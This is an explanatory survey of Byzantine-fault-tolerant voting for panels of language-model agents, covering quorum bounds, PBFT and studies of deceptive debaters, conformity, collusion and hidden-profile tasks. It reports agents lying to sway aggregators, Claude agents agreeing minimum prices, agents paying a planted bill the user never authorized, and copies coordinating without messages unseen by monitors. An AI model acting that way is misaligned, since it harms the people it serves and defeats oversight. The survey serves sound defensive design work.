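# Byzantine-fault-tolerant consensus among language-model agents: provider diversity, cryptographic identity and minority veto

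## What Byzantine agreement guarantees, and what changes when the voters are language models

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to reach a common decision even when some of them fail in arbitrary ways, including by sending false messages to the others. The theory dates from around 1980. In 2026, a series of preprints applied it to groups of language-model agents. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with its own instructions and messages, and often with tools.

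A typical decision for such a group concerns access rights. A company's deployment software uses an account that can read the live system's settings but not change them, and an operator requests write access for it. He and Yu (2026) build their argument on a similar case in *The Honest Quorum Problem*. Suppose four agents each read the request and the same policy, then vote to endorse or reject the change, which goes ahead once three have endorsed it.

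One of the four may crash and never vote. An attacker may have planted instructions in something an agent reads, causing it to vote as the attacker wants, or to report an endorsement to one colleague and a rejection to another. A participant is *Byzantine* if it may do anything, including lying, staying silent or coordinating with others against the group. Sending conflicting messages to different members in the same round is called *equivocation*. An *honest* agent follows the voting rules, whether or not its judgment is good.

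N usually denotes the number of agents, f the maximum number that may be Byzantine, and q the number of endorsements a decision needs. A quorum is any set of at least q agents, and a certificate is the set of signed endorsements showing that a quorum was reached. The panel above has N = 4 and q = 3, and its designers hope it withstands one Byzantine agent (f = 1).

### The Byzantine generals problem

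Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, posed the problem for processors that each hold a private clock or sensor reading and must all end up with the same list of readings. Three processors cannot tolerate one faulty one, although engineers had generally assumed they could, according to Lamport's later note on the paper. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the result as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, because Lamport had noticed how much attention a good story drew to a technical problem.

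In the story a commander sends an order, attack or retreat, to his lieutenants. Some of the officers, possibly the commander himself, are traitors. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- *Agreement*: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- *Validity*: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

No procedure meets both conditions with three officers and one traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and he orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2, now loyal, reports his order truthfully. Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey his order to retreat, so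 the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

The impossibility result for three generals extends to larger groups. If a procedure let 3f officers reach agreement despite f traitors, three generals could solve their own problem by each simulating f of those officers. The three-general problem has no solution, so no such procedure exists and N must be at least 3f + 1.

Four officers can cope with one traitor if the lieutenants use a second round to tell one another what they heard from the commander. If the commander is loyal and sends "attack", each loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from him, "attack" from the other loyal lieutenant and perhaps "retreat" from the traitor, so the majority is right. If the commander is the traitor, he may send three different orders, but all three lieutenants are loyal and share what they received. They therefore hold the same three values, apply the same rule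 (follow the majority, or retreat if there is none) and act alike. This method takes f + 1 rounds to cope with f traitors.

All this applies to word of mouth, where a traitor can misreport what someone else told him. A digital signature is data that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If orders are signed, a lieutenant can no longer invent an order from a loyal commander, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing them. Lamport and colleagues prove that the problem then has a solution for any number of traitors.

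The proof assumes that officers can detect the absence of a message, which they cannot do on the open internet. When messages may arrive arbitrarily late, a silent participant looks the same as a slow one, and the 3f + 1 bound applies again, even with signatures. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why. The group must be able to proceed with N − f answers, since f members may never reply. But the f missing members may be honest and slow, in which case f of those who did answer may be lying. The N − 2f honest answers must still outnumber the f false ones, so N must exceed 3f.

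Neither condition in the generals problem requires the attack to be a good idea. Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a small number of traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to formalize this because it was hard to define a bad plan. Instead, they used a majority vote of the generals' own opinions. A few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and Lamport and colleagues reasoned that neither plan could be called bad in that case. This reasoning is sensible if the loyal generals are competent observers, but that assumption needs scrutiny when the voters are language models.

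### Why overlapping quorums prevent two decisions

The access-rights panel has N = 4 agents, at most f = 1 of them Byzantine, and a certificate needs q = 3 endorsements. If one certificate supported widening an account's access and another supported leaving it unchanged, the two sets of endorsers would share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 agents. At most one of those two is Byzantine, so at least one honest agent would have endorsed both decisions, which the rules forbid. The two certificates therefore cannot both exist, even if the Byzantine agent endorses both decisions.

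The same count gives the general bound. Any two quorums share at least 2q − N agents, and this overlap must be at least f + 1 to guarantee that it includes an honest agent. But q cannot exceed N − f, or f agents could block every decision by staying silent. Substituting q = N − f into the first requirement gives 2(N − f) − N ≥ f + 1, which again simplifies to N ≥ 3f + 1. Seven agents with q = 5 tolerate two Byzantine members, and ten with q = 7 tolerate three. Three agents cannot tolerate even one, because the quorum can be no larger than two if one agent may stay silent, and two such quorums may share only the Byzantine agent.

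The two requirements on q correspond to *safety* and *liveness*. Safety means that the group never decides anything forbidden, which here means never deciding two conflicting things. Liveness means that it eventually reaches a permissible decision. Raising q helps safety but hurts liveness. A panel that requires all four endorsements will never certify two conflicting changes, but any one member can stop it from certifying anything by withholding its endorsement.

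### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

For almost twenty years most of this was too slow to use, or relied on known limits to message delay. Castro and Liskov turned it into a working protocol, usually called PBFT, that keeps copies of one service in step on several machines. The copies are replicas. One of them acts as primary, the rest are backups, and each request from a client passes through three phases:

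1. *Pre-prepare.* The primary assigns the request a sequence number and sends the number, with a digest (a short fingerprint of the request), to the backups. A backup refuses if it has already accepted a different request under that number.
2. *Prepare.* Each backup that accepts announces this to all other replicas. A replica counts the request as prepared when it holds the primary's message and 2f matching announcements from different backups. Together these make a quorum of 2f + 1, and by the overlap argument no rival request can gather one for the same number.
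3. *Commit.* Each replica for which the request is prepared announces that too. A replica with 2f + 1 matching commit messages carries out the request, after all those with lower numbers, and sends the result to the client. The client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas report the same one, since at least one of them must be honest.

The commit phase is needed in case the primary fails partway through. Backups run timers, and if a request takes too long, they call for a *view change*, which makes the next replica in line the primary. The new primary must collect reports from 2f + 1 replicas of what they had prepared. If a request committed at any honest replica, then at least one honest replica among those 2f + 1 had prepared it, and the request keeps its number under the new primary. Safety therefore never depends on how fast messages travel, and liveness requires only that delays do not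 keep growing forever.

Castro and Liskov ran a file service on four replicas, enough to tolerate one faulty replica, and it took 3% longer on a standard benchmark than the ordinary unreplicated service. No replica failed during those measurements, so the 3% is the slowdown in normal operation.

### What language models change

PBFT and related protocols assume that non-faulty replicas compute the same, correct result, a condition that ordinary software easily meets. Lamport and colleagues write that majority voting assumes that "all the nonfaulty processors will produce the same output". Castro and Liskov require replicas to start in the same state and to be deterministic, which means that the same operation on the same state always gives the same result. Non-faulty replicas then need only agree on the order of requests to produce the same results.

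A language model, by contrast, computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random. Even when an operator sets the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the most probable token, its answers to the same prompt can still differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computer arithmetic rounds, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the order of addition depends on the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, those last digits can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the text can then differ.

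*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured the effect on small models. For a model with half a billion parameters, in a number format common in deployment, moving from a batch of 1 to a batch of 32 changed the top token at 320 of 32,640 steps, or about 1%. Repeating the run with the same batch changed nothing. Even a 1% rate can affect many long answers, and 53.8% of the model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. A change to training reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. A different token does not necessarily change the verdict, which is what matters to a panel voting on access rights.

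Engineers can remove this source of variation with code that adds in a fixed order regardless of the batch, though this code runs somewhat slower. Several copies of one model would then behave like proper replicas, as long as the provider doesn't change the model; *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name. A panel of different models would still word their answers differently. A deterministic model can also still be wrong, and if it misreads the access policy, it will misread it the same way every time.

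PBFT compares digests, so "approve" and "approved, with the usual logging" count as different answers. A common solution is to have agents vote on a fixed proposal with fixed options. In He and Yu's design, for instance, each agent endorses, rejects or abstains, and a deterministic function groups proposals that have the same practical outcome. PBFT does something similar for values on which replicas would naturally differ, such as a file's last-modified time. The primary proposes a value and the group agrees on it, which requires a deterministic rule that replicas can use to check whether the value is acceptable. Such a rule is easy to write for a timestamp, but there is usually none for deciding whether it is safe to widen an account's access, which is why anyone would ask language models to decide.

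What an agent reads can also change how it votes. A false message gives a classical replica bad data but does not change its program. Language-model agents often exchange arguments before they vote, and they take in those arguments through the same process that weighs the request. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) starts from the problem that an agent revising its answer in light of its neighbours' answers cannot tell from its local view which neighbours to trust. One Byzantine agent may therefore persuade honest agents, who still follow the voting rules, and the attacker then controls more than one vote even though only one agent is Byzantine.

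*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes too far in concluding from such points, and from the fact that the share of compromised agents can grow while a system runs, that classical guarantees do not apply to networks of these agents. The overlap argument requires only that at most f members are Byzantine and that honest members never endorse two conflicting decisions. A few lines of code around each agent can enforce the second condition by refusing to sign twice, however erratic the model is. A panel of language models can therefore still have a guarantee against two conflicting certificates. It loses the assurance that the certified decision should go through, which in classical systems came from each honest replica running the correct program. The 3f + 1 bound also describes what some algorithm can achieve, and as Anand and Pappas (2026)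 stress in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, it does not guarantee that agents instructed to reach agreement will behave like that algorithm.

### Agreeing on one value, and getting the right one

A group vote can serve two purposes, which discussions of language-model panels often conflate. The first is to have every participant act on the same value. Machines that share a lock or a ledger need this, and often it matters little which value they settle on. The second is to get the right answer more often than a single voter would. Byzantine agreement serves the first purpose. Whether a vote also improves the answer depends on how the voters' mistakes are related, which cannot be determined by counting signatures.

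Take five voters who are each wrong 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and let the majority decide. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them err on the same question:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.058

If five voters are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time, less than a third as often as any one voter. If the five always err together, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time, and four of the voters add only cost. With eleven voters of the same quality, the majority's error rate falls to about 1.2% if their errors are independent but stays at 20% if they err together. Real panels fall somewhere between these two cases, and measurement is needed to determine where.

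*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses voting to find the right answer. It treats a model's mistakes as non-malicious faults, like crashes, and concludes that a majority vote among 2f + 1 agents suffices where Byzantine agreement would need 3f + 1. This is correct if a trusted program counts the votes, because an agent that reports to a single counter cannot tell different members different things. But f is now the largest number of agents that will be wrong on the same question. A designer can calculate how often more than f agents will be wrong if their mistakes are independent, but if the agents share mistakes, there may be no useful f below N.

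Correlated failure was already a known problem in classical systems. The bound holds even if the f faulty replicas collude, but it fails if one more replica is faulty, so anything that makes replicas fail together can push the number of faults above f. Castro and Liskov therefore wanted each replica to run a different implementation of the service on a different operating system, with its own password and administrator. They acknowledged that their protocol cannot mask an error that occurs at all replicas.

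For language-model agents, the list of things to keep separate is longer and harder to inspect. He and Yu name model weights and lineage, training data, prompts, retrieval sources, tools, evidence, reasoning scaffolds and the provider's infrastructure. *Shared substrate* here means whatever several agents have in common that can make them fail together, and a *common-mode failure* is the failure of many agents from one such cause. If the four agents that review the access request are copies of one model with one prompt, a phrase in the request that misleads one of them will probably mislead all four, and the certificate will still be valid.

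Proposals for language-model panels add three things to the basic quorum. *Provider diversity* draws the agents from different companies' models, in the hope that they will make the same mistakes less often. *Cryptographic identity* gives each agent its own signing key, so that nobody can forge its vote and an agent that votes both ways leaves proof of it. A valid signature does not, however, show that the agent judged well. A *minority veto* lets a fixed number of rejections, smaller than a majority, block a decision, so that a few agents can stop it if they notice a fault the rest have missed.

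## How one agent, or the pull of the majority, can steer a group

Quorum rules limit how many votes an attacker can cast, but they don't stop it from persuading other voters. An early majority can also sway agents that read one another's answers before deciding, even if every agent is honest. The damage depends largely on whether the agent making the final choice can check what it reads.

### One deceptive agent in a Mixture of Agents

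A Mixture of Agents arranges language models in layers, and each layer reads and merges the previous layer's answers. In a common version with seven agents, three models answer a question independently. Three more each receive the question and all three answers, then write an improved answer. The seventh, the aggregator, reads the improved answers and writes the final one. There is no vote, so the result depends on which answers are convincing to the aggregator.

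In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) made one of the first six agents deceptive and measured the effect on two tests. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares answers to 805 open-ended questions with those from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the length-adjusted share of comparisons won. For this test, the deceptive agent had instructions to argue against the answers it received, with false evidence if that helped. QuALITY asks multiple-choice questions about long passages. The honest agents knew the right option and argued for it without naming it, while the deceptive agent argued for a wrong option and against the right one. The aggregator did not see the passage.

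| Test | Aggregator alone | All agents honest | One deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 38.1% | 49.2% | 37.9% |
| QuALITY, the other six agents each have the full passage | 46.2% | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| QuALITY, passage split among the agents | 37.9% | 92.8% | 44.3% |

The aggregator was Llama 3.1 70B in the first two rows and Mixtral 8x22B in the third. On AlpacaEval, one deceptive agent erased the entire gain from the other agents. The fall from 92.8% to 44.3% on QuALITY is the worst case Wolf and colleagues found. The setup favoured the deceptive agent, because the aggregator had nothing to check the arguments against and each honest agent had only part of the passage. Accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points when they removed the deceptive agent's argument along with its share of the passage, so missing information doesn't explain the loss.

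False arguments also got through honest agents. With the full passage available and three of the six agents lying, accuracy fell to 23.2% when all three liars were in the first layer, even though the second-layer agents were honest, had the passage and knew the right option. Accuracy was 64.2% when the liars were in the second layer, where they read honest answers before writing their own. Deceptive agents that ignored those honest answers did more harm.

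On QuALITY, a larger aggregator reduced the accuracy lost to a deceptive agent. With the full passage, one deceptive agent lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 71.8% for an 8-billion-parameter aggregator, but only from 99.0% to 91.8% for a 405-billion-parameter one. On AlpacaEval, the loss was about the same at every aggregator size.

The best defence on QuALITY converts the three second-layer answers into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, sorts them into two clusters and drops the smaller one before the aggregator reads the answers. It restored the full score on AlpacaEval and raised accuracy in the split-passage test from 44% to 82%. Running the aggregator on different subsets of the answers and taking a majority vote of the results reached only 61%, possibly because the false answer is in four of the seven non-empty subsets.

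Wolf and colleagues tested these defences against a single deceptive agent. If two of the three second-layer answers were deceptive and similar, the filter would tend to discard the honest one. It would also tend to discard the answer of a lone honest agent that had noticed a fault the others missed, which is a serious drawback for a panel meant to catch faults.

### How often debate turns right answers wrong

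In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. In an early attack on this setup, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) placed one persuasive adversary in debates among three agents, and accuracy fell by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points.

A group's accuracy can drop because honest agents switch to wrong answers or because they are outvoted. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these two effects separately. Five GPT-4o agents answered 100 questions, read one another's answers and revised their own once. A GPT-4o orchestrator then read the revised answers and wrote the final one. At most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

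The group's final answer was easier to change. Of the questions that the group answered correctly without an attack, it got 7.6% or 14.8% wrong with one compromised agent, depending on how that agent chose its wrong answer. With three compromised agents, it got 28.3% wrong when all three pushed the same wrong answer and 11.3% wrong when each chose its own. The counts are small (28.3% is 15 of 53 questions), so the gap between 7.6% and 14.8% may be mostly noise.

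Since so few honest agents switched, most of the damage probably occurred when the orchestrator merged the answers. The orchestrator still did much better than a simple majority vote, which three colluding agents out of five would win every time. But when Liu and colleagues compromised the orchestrator instead of the debaters, every answer that had been right became wrong.

An honest agent can also give up a right answer without adopting the attacker's. In one debate, both honest agents began with the right film title, *Avatar*, but switched to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous" after reading three false answers. A panel that needs a fixed number of endorsements could lose an honest agent's vote this way.

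Newer models resisted much better. With three colluding agents, the group lost 6.9% of its right answers when every agent ran GPT-5 and 3.3% when every agent ran GPT-6 Astra. Changing the prompt seems less promising. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that agents promised a payoff for correct answers abandoned right answers about as often as without the promise, and in many cases more often.

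The 3.26% figure applies to questions with a factual answer. Agents that could take actions were easier to mislead. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the user authorized only an address update, but text that an attacker had planted in a shared file led the agents to a bill with payment instructions. A single agent read the bill and changed only the address. In the group, two of the five agents initially recommended paying, all five did after the debate, and the orchestrator sent the money. This is one case, but across the tests with text planted in a shared resource, the group did worse than a single agent on 11 of 12 measures. Deciding on access rights is more like these tasks than like answering factual questions.

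### Conformity without an attacker

An agent may also adopt a position just because the majority holds it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, isolated this tendency by giving agents no other basis for choosing. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

The experiments used ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, and every agent in a group ran the same model. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. A program then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it the current choices of all the others and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt did not ask them to agree.

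If N₊ agents hold the first option and N₋ hold the second, the lead of the first option is m = (N₊ − N₋)/N. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the group is evenly split. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, sets how steep the curve is. At β = 0 an agent's choice is a coin toss, and at very high β it almost always joins the majority.

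Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold the first option, so that m = 0.2. If β = 1, the next agent chooses that option with probability 0.60, which matches the existing split. If β = 3, the probability rises to 0.77, so the lead tends to grow. Leads die out when β is below 1 and build up when it is above 1.

Complete agreement requires a stronger pull. Even when everyone agrees, an agent that chooses again will switch away with probability about e^(−2β). A group of N agents will therefore have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters, which is less than one only if β exceeds (ln N)/2. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β also fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which its agents would practically never reach consensus. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above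 the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

All these models are old, and the task had no right answer. With no other information available, agents were not wrong to follow the majority, so the study measures their tendency to do so rather than any resulting harm. As De Marzo told ScienceAlert, it does not show that agents can already work together on complex tasks. A review panel of four or seven agents is far below any of these limits. It matters more for such a panel that the majority force tended to be strongest in small groups, although the smallest groups in the study had ten members.

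Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement on newer models. For Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek, the majority force did not weaken with group size, which implies no upper limit on group size. GPT-4o's did weaken, but the decline disappeared when the prompt stated how many agents held each option. Two results cast doubt on Itkin's conclusion that the limit comes from difficulty in reading a narrow majority off a long list. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference in simple counting tasks as lists grew longer, and GPT-4o's answers did not get worse with group size when Itkin asked it only which option was more common. The model may count well enough but fail to use the count when it chooses. Itkin's paper is a single-author preprint, and its estimates of the limits differ widely from the original ones, so the contrast between older and newer models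 is more reliable than any particular estimate.

Real decisions are rarely between meaningless options. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran the experiment on nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 100 pairs of opinions on subjects from immigration to pizza. They added one term to the equation, a bias h towards one of the options:

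P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A large enough majority for one option can outweigh an agent's bias toward the other. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, for example, an agent chooses the first option 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 4% of the time when all the others hold the second. A large group that starts out almost unanimous for the second option will stay at about 94% for it, even though every member is biased toward the first. At β = 2, this can happen for any bias up to about 0.27. With a larger bias, the group drifts back to the option its members prefer.

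De Marzo and colleagues found that a group could get stuck in this way on about 30% of the opinion pairs for GPT-5 mini and about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They call this state misaligned, meaning only that the group has settled against its members' own leaning. An attacker can cause it by joining the group temporarily. In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, joined 50 ordinary ones, and the group kept its new majority after the 35 left. For some pairs, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough.

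These experiments leave out most of what would help an agent resist. The agents saw only a list of opinions, without arguments or their own previous choice, and had to reply with only an opinion. The models that can reason before answering did little or no reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' debates, where agents had their own evidence and gave reasons, few moved from a right answer to a wrong one. Conformity is therefore likely to be most dangerous on questions of judgment, where an agent has little evidence of its own.

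### Votes before and after discussion

Suppose two of the four agents on the access-rights panel would reject the request on first reading. If they vote before seeing one another's views, the request gets only two of the three endorsements it needs and fails. If they talk first and both doubters switch to approval, the request gets a certificate with four valid signatures and no record that half the panel initially objected.

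Discussion can also remove the statistical benefit of having several voters. If every agent follows whichever one speaks first, the majority is wrong as often as that one agent. A sealed vote preserves any independence the agents already had but cannot add to it, so agents that have all read the same misleading document may still all vote the same way.

Sealing votes is simple when a trusted program collects them and reveals them together. Without such a program, each agent can first publish a digest of its vote combined with a random number, then reveal both once all the digests are in. Without the random number, anyone could work out a vote by computing the digests of the few possible votes, such as "endorse" and "reject", and seeing which one matched. An agent that sees the others' votes and then refuses to reveal its own can count as abstaining.

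Some direct evidence supports keeping first answers independent, though it comes from older models. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) ran debates among Llama 3 agents. On one set of multi-step reasoning questions, accuracy fell slightly as the number of discussion rounds before the vote rose from one to ten, although it jumped back up in the last round. Having every agent draft an answer before any contact raised accuracy by up to 3.3%. The agents then discussed their drafts, so this result supports sealed first votes only indirectly. The agents were also agreeable. When they could approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of those debates ended without a decision.

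Discussion can also improve a group's answers. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which debate between two agents substantially improved factual accuracy. *CRAwDAD* (2025) paired two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on questions about cause and effect. When their first answers differed, debate was far more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. Debate helped partly because the more persuasive model, Qwen3, was also the better reasoner. But Qwen3's answers tended to look convincing even when they were wrong, so a panel can't assume that the more persuasive model in every pair will also be the better reasoner.

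Group composition also affects the outcome of a debate. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time for every model tested. The overall success of debate depended on whether agents could overturn an incorrect majority, and conformity also does the most damage when the majority is wrong.

A sealed vote cannot overturn such a majority, because it counts votes without comparing the evidence behind them. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, an attacker planted forged documents in the databases of three of the five agents. Those three named the wrong person, the other two named the right one, and no agent changed its answer during the debate. A vote would have chosen the wrong name, three to two, but the orchestrator compared the documents each side relied on and chose the right name.

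It therefore makes sense to take a sealed vote first and hold a discussion if the agents disagree. If they all agree on a wrong answer, discussion is unlikely to help, because no agent will argue for the right one. After a discussion, the panel can vote again and keep both sets of ballots, so that reviewers can see which agents changed their votes. It could also require an agent that withdraws a rejection to name the fact or policy clause that answered its objection. Reviewers can look up a cited clause, which helps them catch a reason the agent might have invented.

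## Collusion and misplaced trust in groups built on one model

A sealed vote stops agents from following one another's answers, but copies of one model may give the same answer anyway. They may also work together against the people they serve, or believe one another too readily. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) reports the widest set of experiments on such groups. Groups of Claude agents set prices, pooled facts and judged unreliable reports, among other tasks. The report is a company blog post about the company's own models, and it describes some experiments in much more detail than others.

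### Collusion and correlated behaviour

*Collusion* here means that two or more agents influence one another's choices, through private messages or public actions that the others can see, and thereby gain something at the expense of someone outside their group. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, in which a group colludes if its members have communicated, directly or by observing one another's past actions, and then all take a harmful action. Ideally they would also require that the communication caused the action. Checking this means rerunning the episode without the communication, which is often impossible, so they require only a correlation.

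*Correlated behaviour* can arise without agents influencing one another. Agents with the same weights and similar instructions often do the same thing because they process the same input in the same way. When 30 agents running one model started building a game at the same time, 18 named their branch (a separate line of changes to the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several of Anthropic's agents across several runs chose the same title for their first story.

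These coincidences were harmless, but others caused harm. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automated requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. This was not collusion, because no agent gained from it.

Collusion and correlated behaviour need different remedies. Cutting the channels between agents can stop collusion, but it does nothing about copies that would have acted alike anyway. Using different models may reduce correlated behaviour, but agents running different models can still collude. One way to tell the two problems apart is to give the same agents the same inputs with no contact between them, not even a view of one another's public actions. If they still act alike, the similarity cannot be due to their influence on one another.

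### How copies can coordinate without messages

An agent that wants to match another agent's choice normally has to ask or guess. If the two are copies of the same model with similar instructions and information, each can instead use its own inclination as a good forecast of what the other will do.

Suppose a model has three options and picks them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Two copies that choose independently will match with probability

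0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44

This is already better than the 0.33 they would get by choosing evenly among the three. If each copy reasons that the other probably leans the same way, and so always picks its own most likely option, the two will always match. They need no messages to do this, so a monitor that reads all their communications would find no sign of coordination.

Anthropic's examples show copies acting alike, but they do not show that any agent reasoned in this way. Acting alike also does not guarantee the agents a good result. Anthropic had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The agents could talk to one another but settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which cut their own rewards.

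Copies do not always choose alike either. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) ran simulated committees in which every agent was a copy of Qwen3-14B, a small open model. In 900 discussions, some members were told to steer the vote towards the worse option, but also told that the choice was theirs. Of these agents, 1,802 complied, either by voting for that option or by privately agreeing to, and 560 refused. The same weights produced both responses because the discussions covered many subjects and the model's output was partly random. The designer of a panel of copies can't count on them to vote as a block, or on any of them to dissent.

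### Price competition

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers buy from the cheapest. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximize its own profit. If the wholesale price is 10 and everyone charges 15, a seller that charges 14.99 takes all the sales. Its rivals have the same incentive to undercut, so competition should push the price down towards 10.

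Repetition changes the incentive. Let Π be the total profit per round at some high price, shared equally by n sellers. A seller that undercuts the others earns almost Π once, but if they respond by dropping their prices to cost, it earns nothing afterwards. Suppose it values each round at a fraction δ of the one before. Keeping to the high price is then worthwhile if

(Π/n) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

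Three sellers can sustain the high price if δ is at least 2/3, while eight need a δ of at least 7/8. In this textbook calculation, the sellers have to see one another's prices, but they don't have to talk.

When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public board that listed the prices.

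The first result is clearly collusion. The second is harder to judge, because Anthropic does not report the prices, the number of runs or which Claude models played. Identical sellers that compete hard also end up charging the same price, just above wholesale, so matching prices indicate collusion only if they stayed well above that level. The agents could also still see the board, so the test can't distinguish sellers that reacted to one another's listings from copies that arrived at the same price independently. Anthropic's interpretation is still plausible. Rose and colleagues cite earlier work by Fish and colleagues (2024), in which language-model pricing agents reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude.

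Agents on a review panel could collude without a private channel if they both submit requests for access and vote on one another's requests, and all the votes are visible. Each agent could then reward those that endorsed it last time by voting for their requests.

### Facts that only one agent holds

Anthropic's second experiment used *hidden profile* tasks, which psychologists developed to study human groups. For example, four agents might have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows a different point in favour of the second. Each agent alone would count three points to one for the first candidate, but if they pooled what they know, they would count four to three for the second.

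In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as candidates, investments or properties, and then voted. The facts that all four agents had supported the wrong option, but the facts that individual agents held should together have decided the vote for the right one. Each model played 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the right option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other Claude models. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

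For comparison, four agents voting by coin toss would produce at least three votes for the right option 31% of the time. The weaker groups therefore benefited little or not at all from most of the knowledge needed for a near-perfect score. Anthropic connects the result to research on human groups, in which members either never mention the facts that only they know or don't press them once a consensus has formed. The score alone does not show how often each happened.

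The result complicates the case for taking a sealed vote first and discussing only if the agents disagree. In a hidden profile, the sealed vote may well be unanimous and wrong, and the group would then skip the discussion that could have brought out the missing facts. If panel members read different logs or documents, each could first list the relevant facts it found, without saying how it intends to vote, and the sealed vote would follow. This should preserve some independence of judgment while giving every voter the same evidence, although Anthropic did not report testing this procedure.

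### When to believe a lone report

An agent in a hidden-profile group needs to take a single colleague's information seriously. In Anthropic's third experiment, doing so was risky. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, that depended on conditions it could not observe. It relied on four scouts, which were scripts rather than language models, and each reported on an overlapping part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision, and nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

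Because the reports overlapped, the liar would eventually contradict an honest scout. Anthropic compared the listener with a simple rule that averages all the reports and an ideal rule that ignores the liar. Newer models came closer to the ideal. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

Anthropic concludes that no single trust setting can fix both problems, because more suspicious agents would dismiss a colleague who is right and more open ones would be easier to manipulate. Anthropic infers this from the two experiments and reports no test in which it made the same agents more or less trusting. An example shows why the inference is reasonable. Suppose an agent believes a report only when a second agent confirms it. This rule works against the lying scout, because other scouts can see some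 of the same things. In a hidden profile, however, it discards the facts that should settle the question, because only one agent has them. The opposite rule, believing anything that no one contradicts, accepts those facts but also any lie that the other agents can't check.

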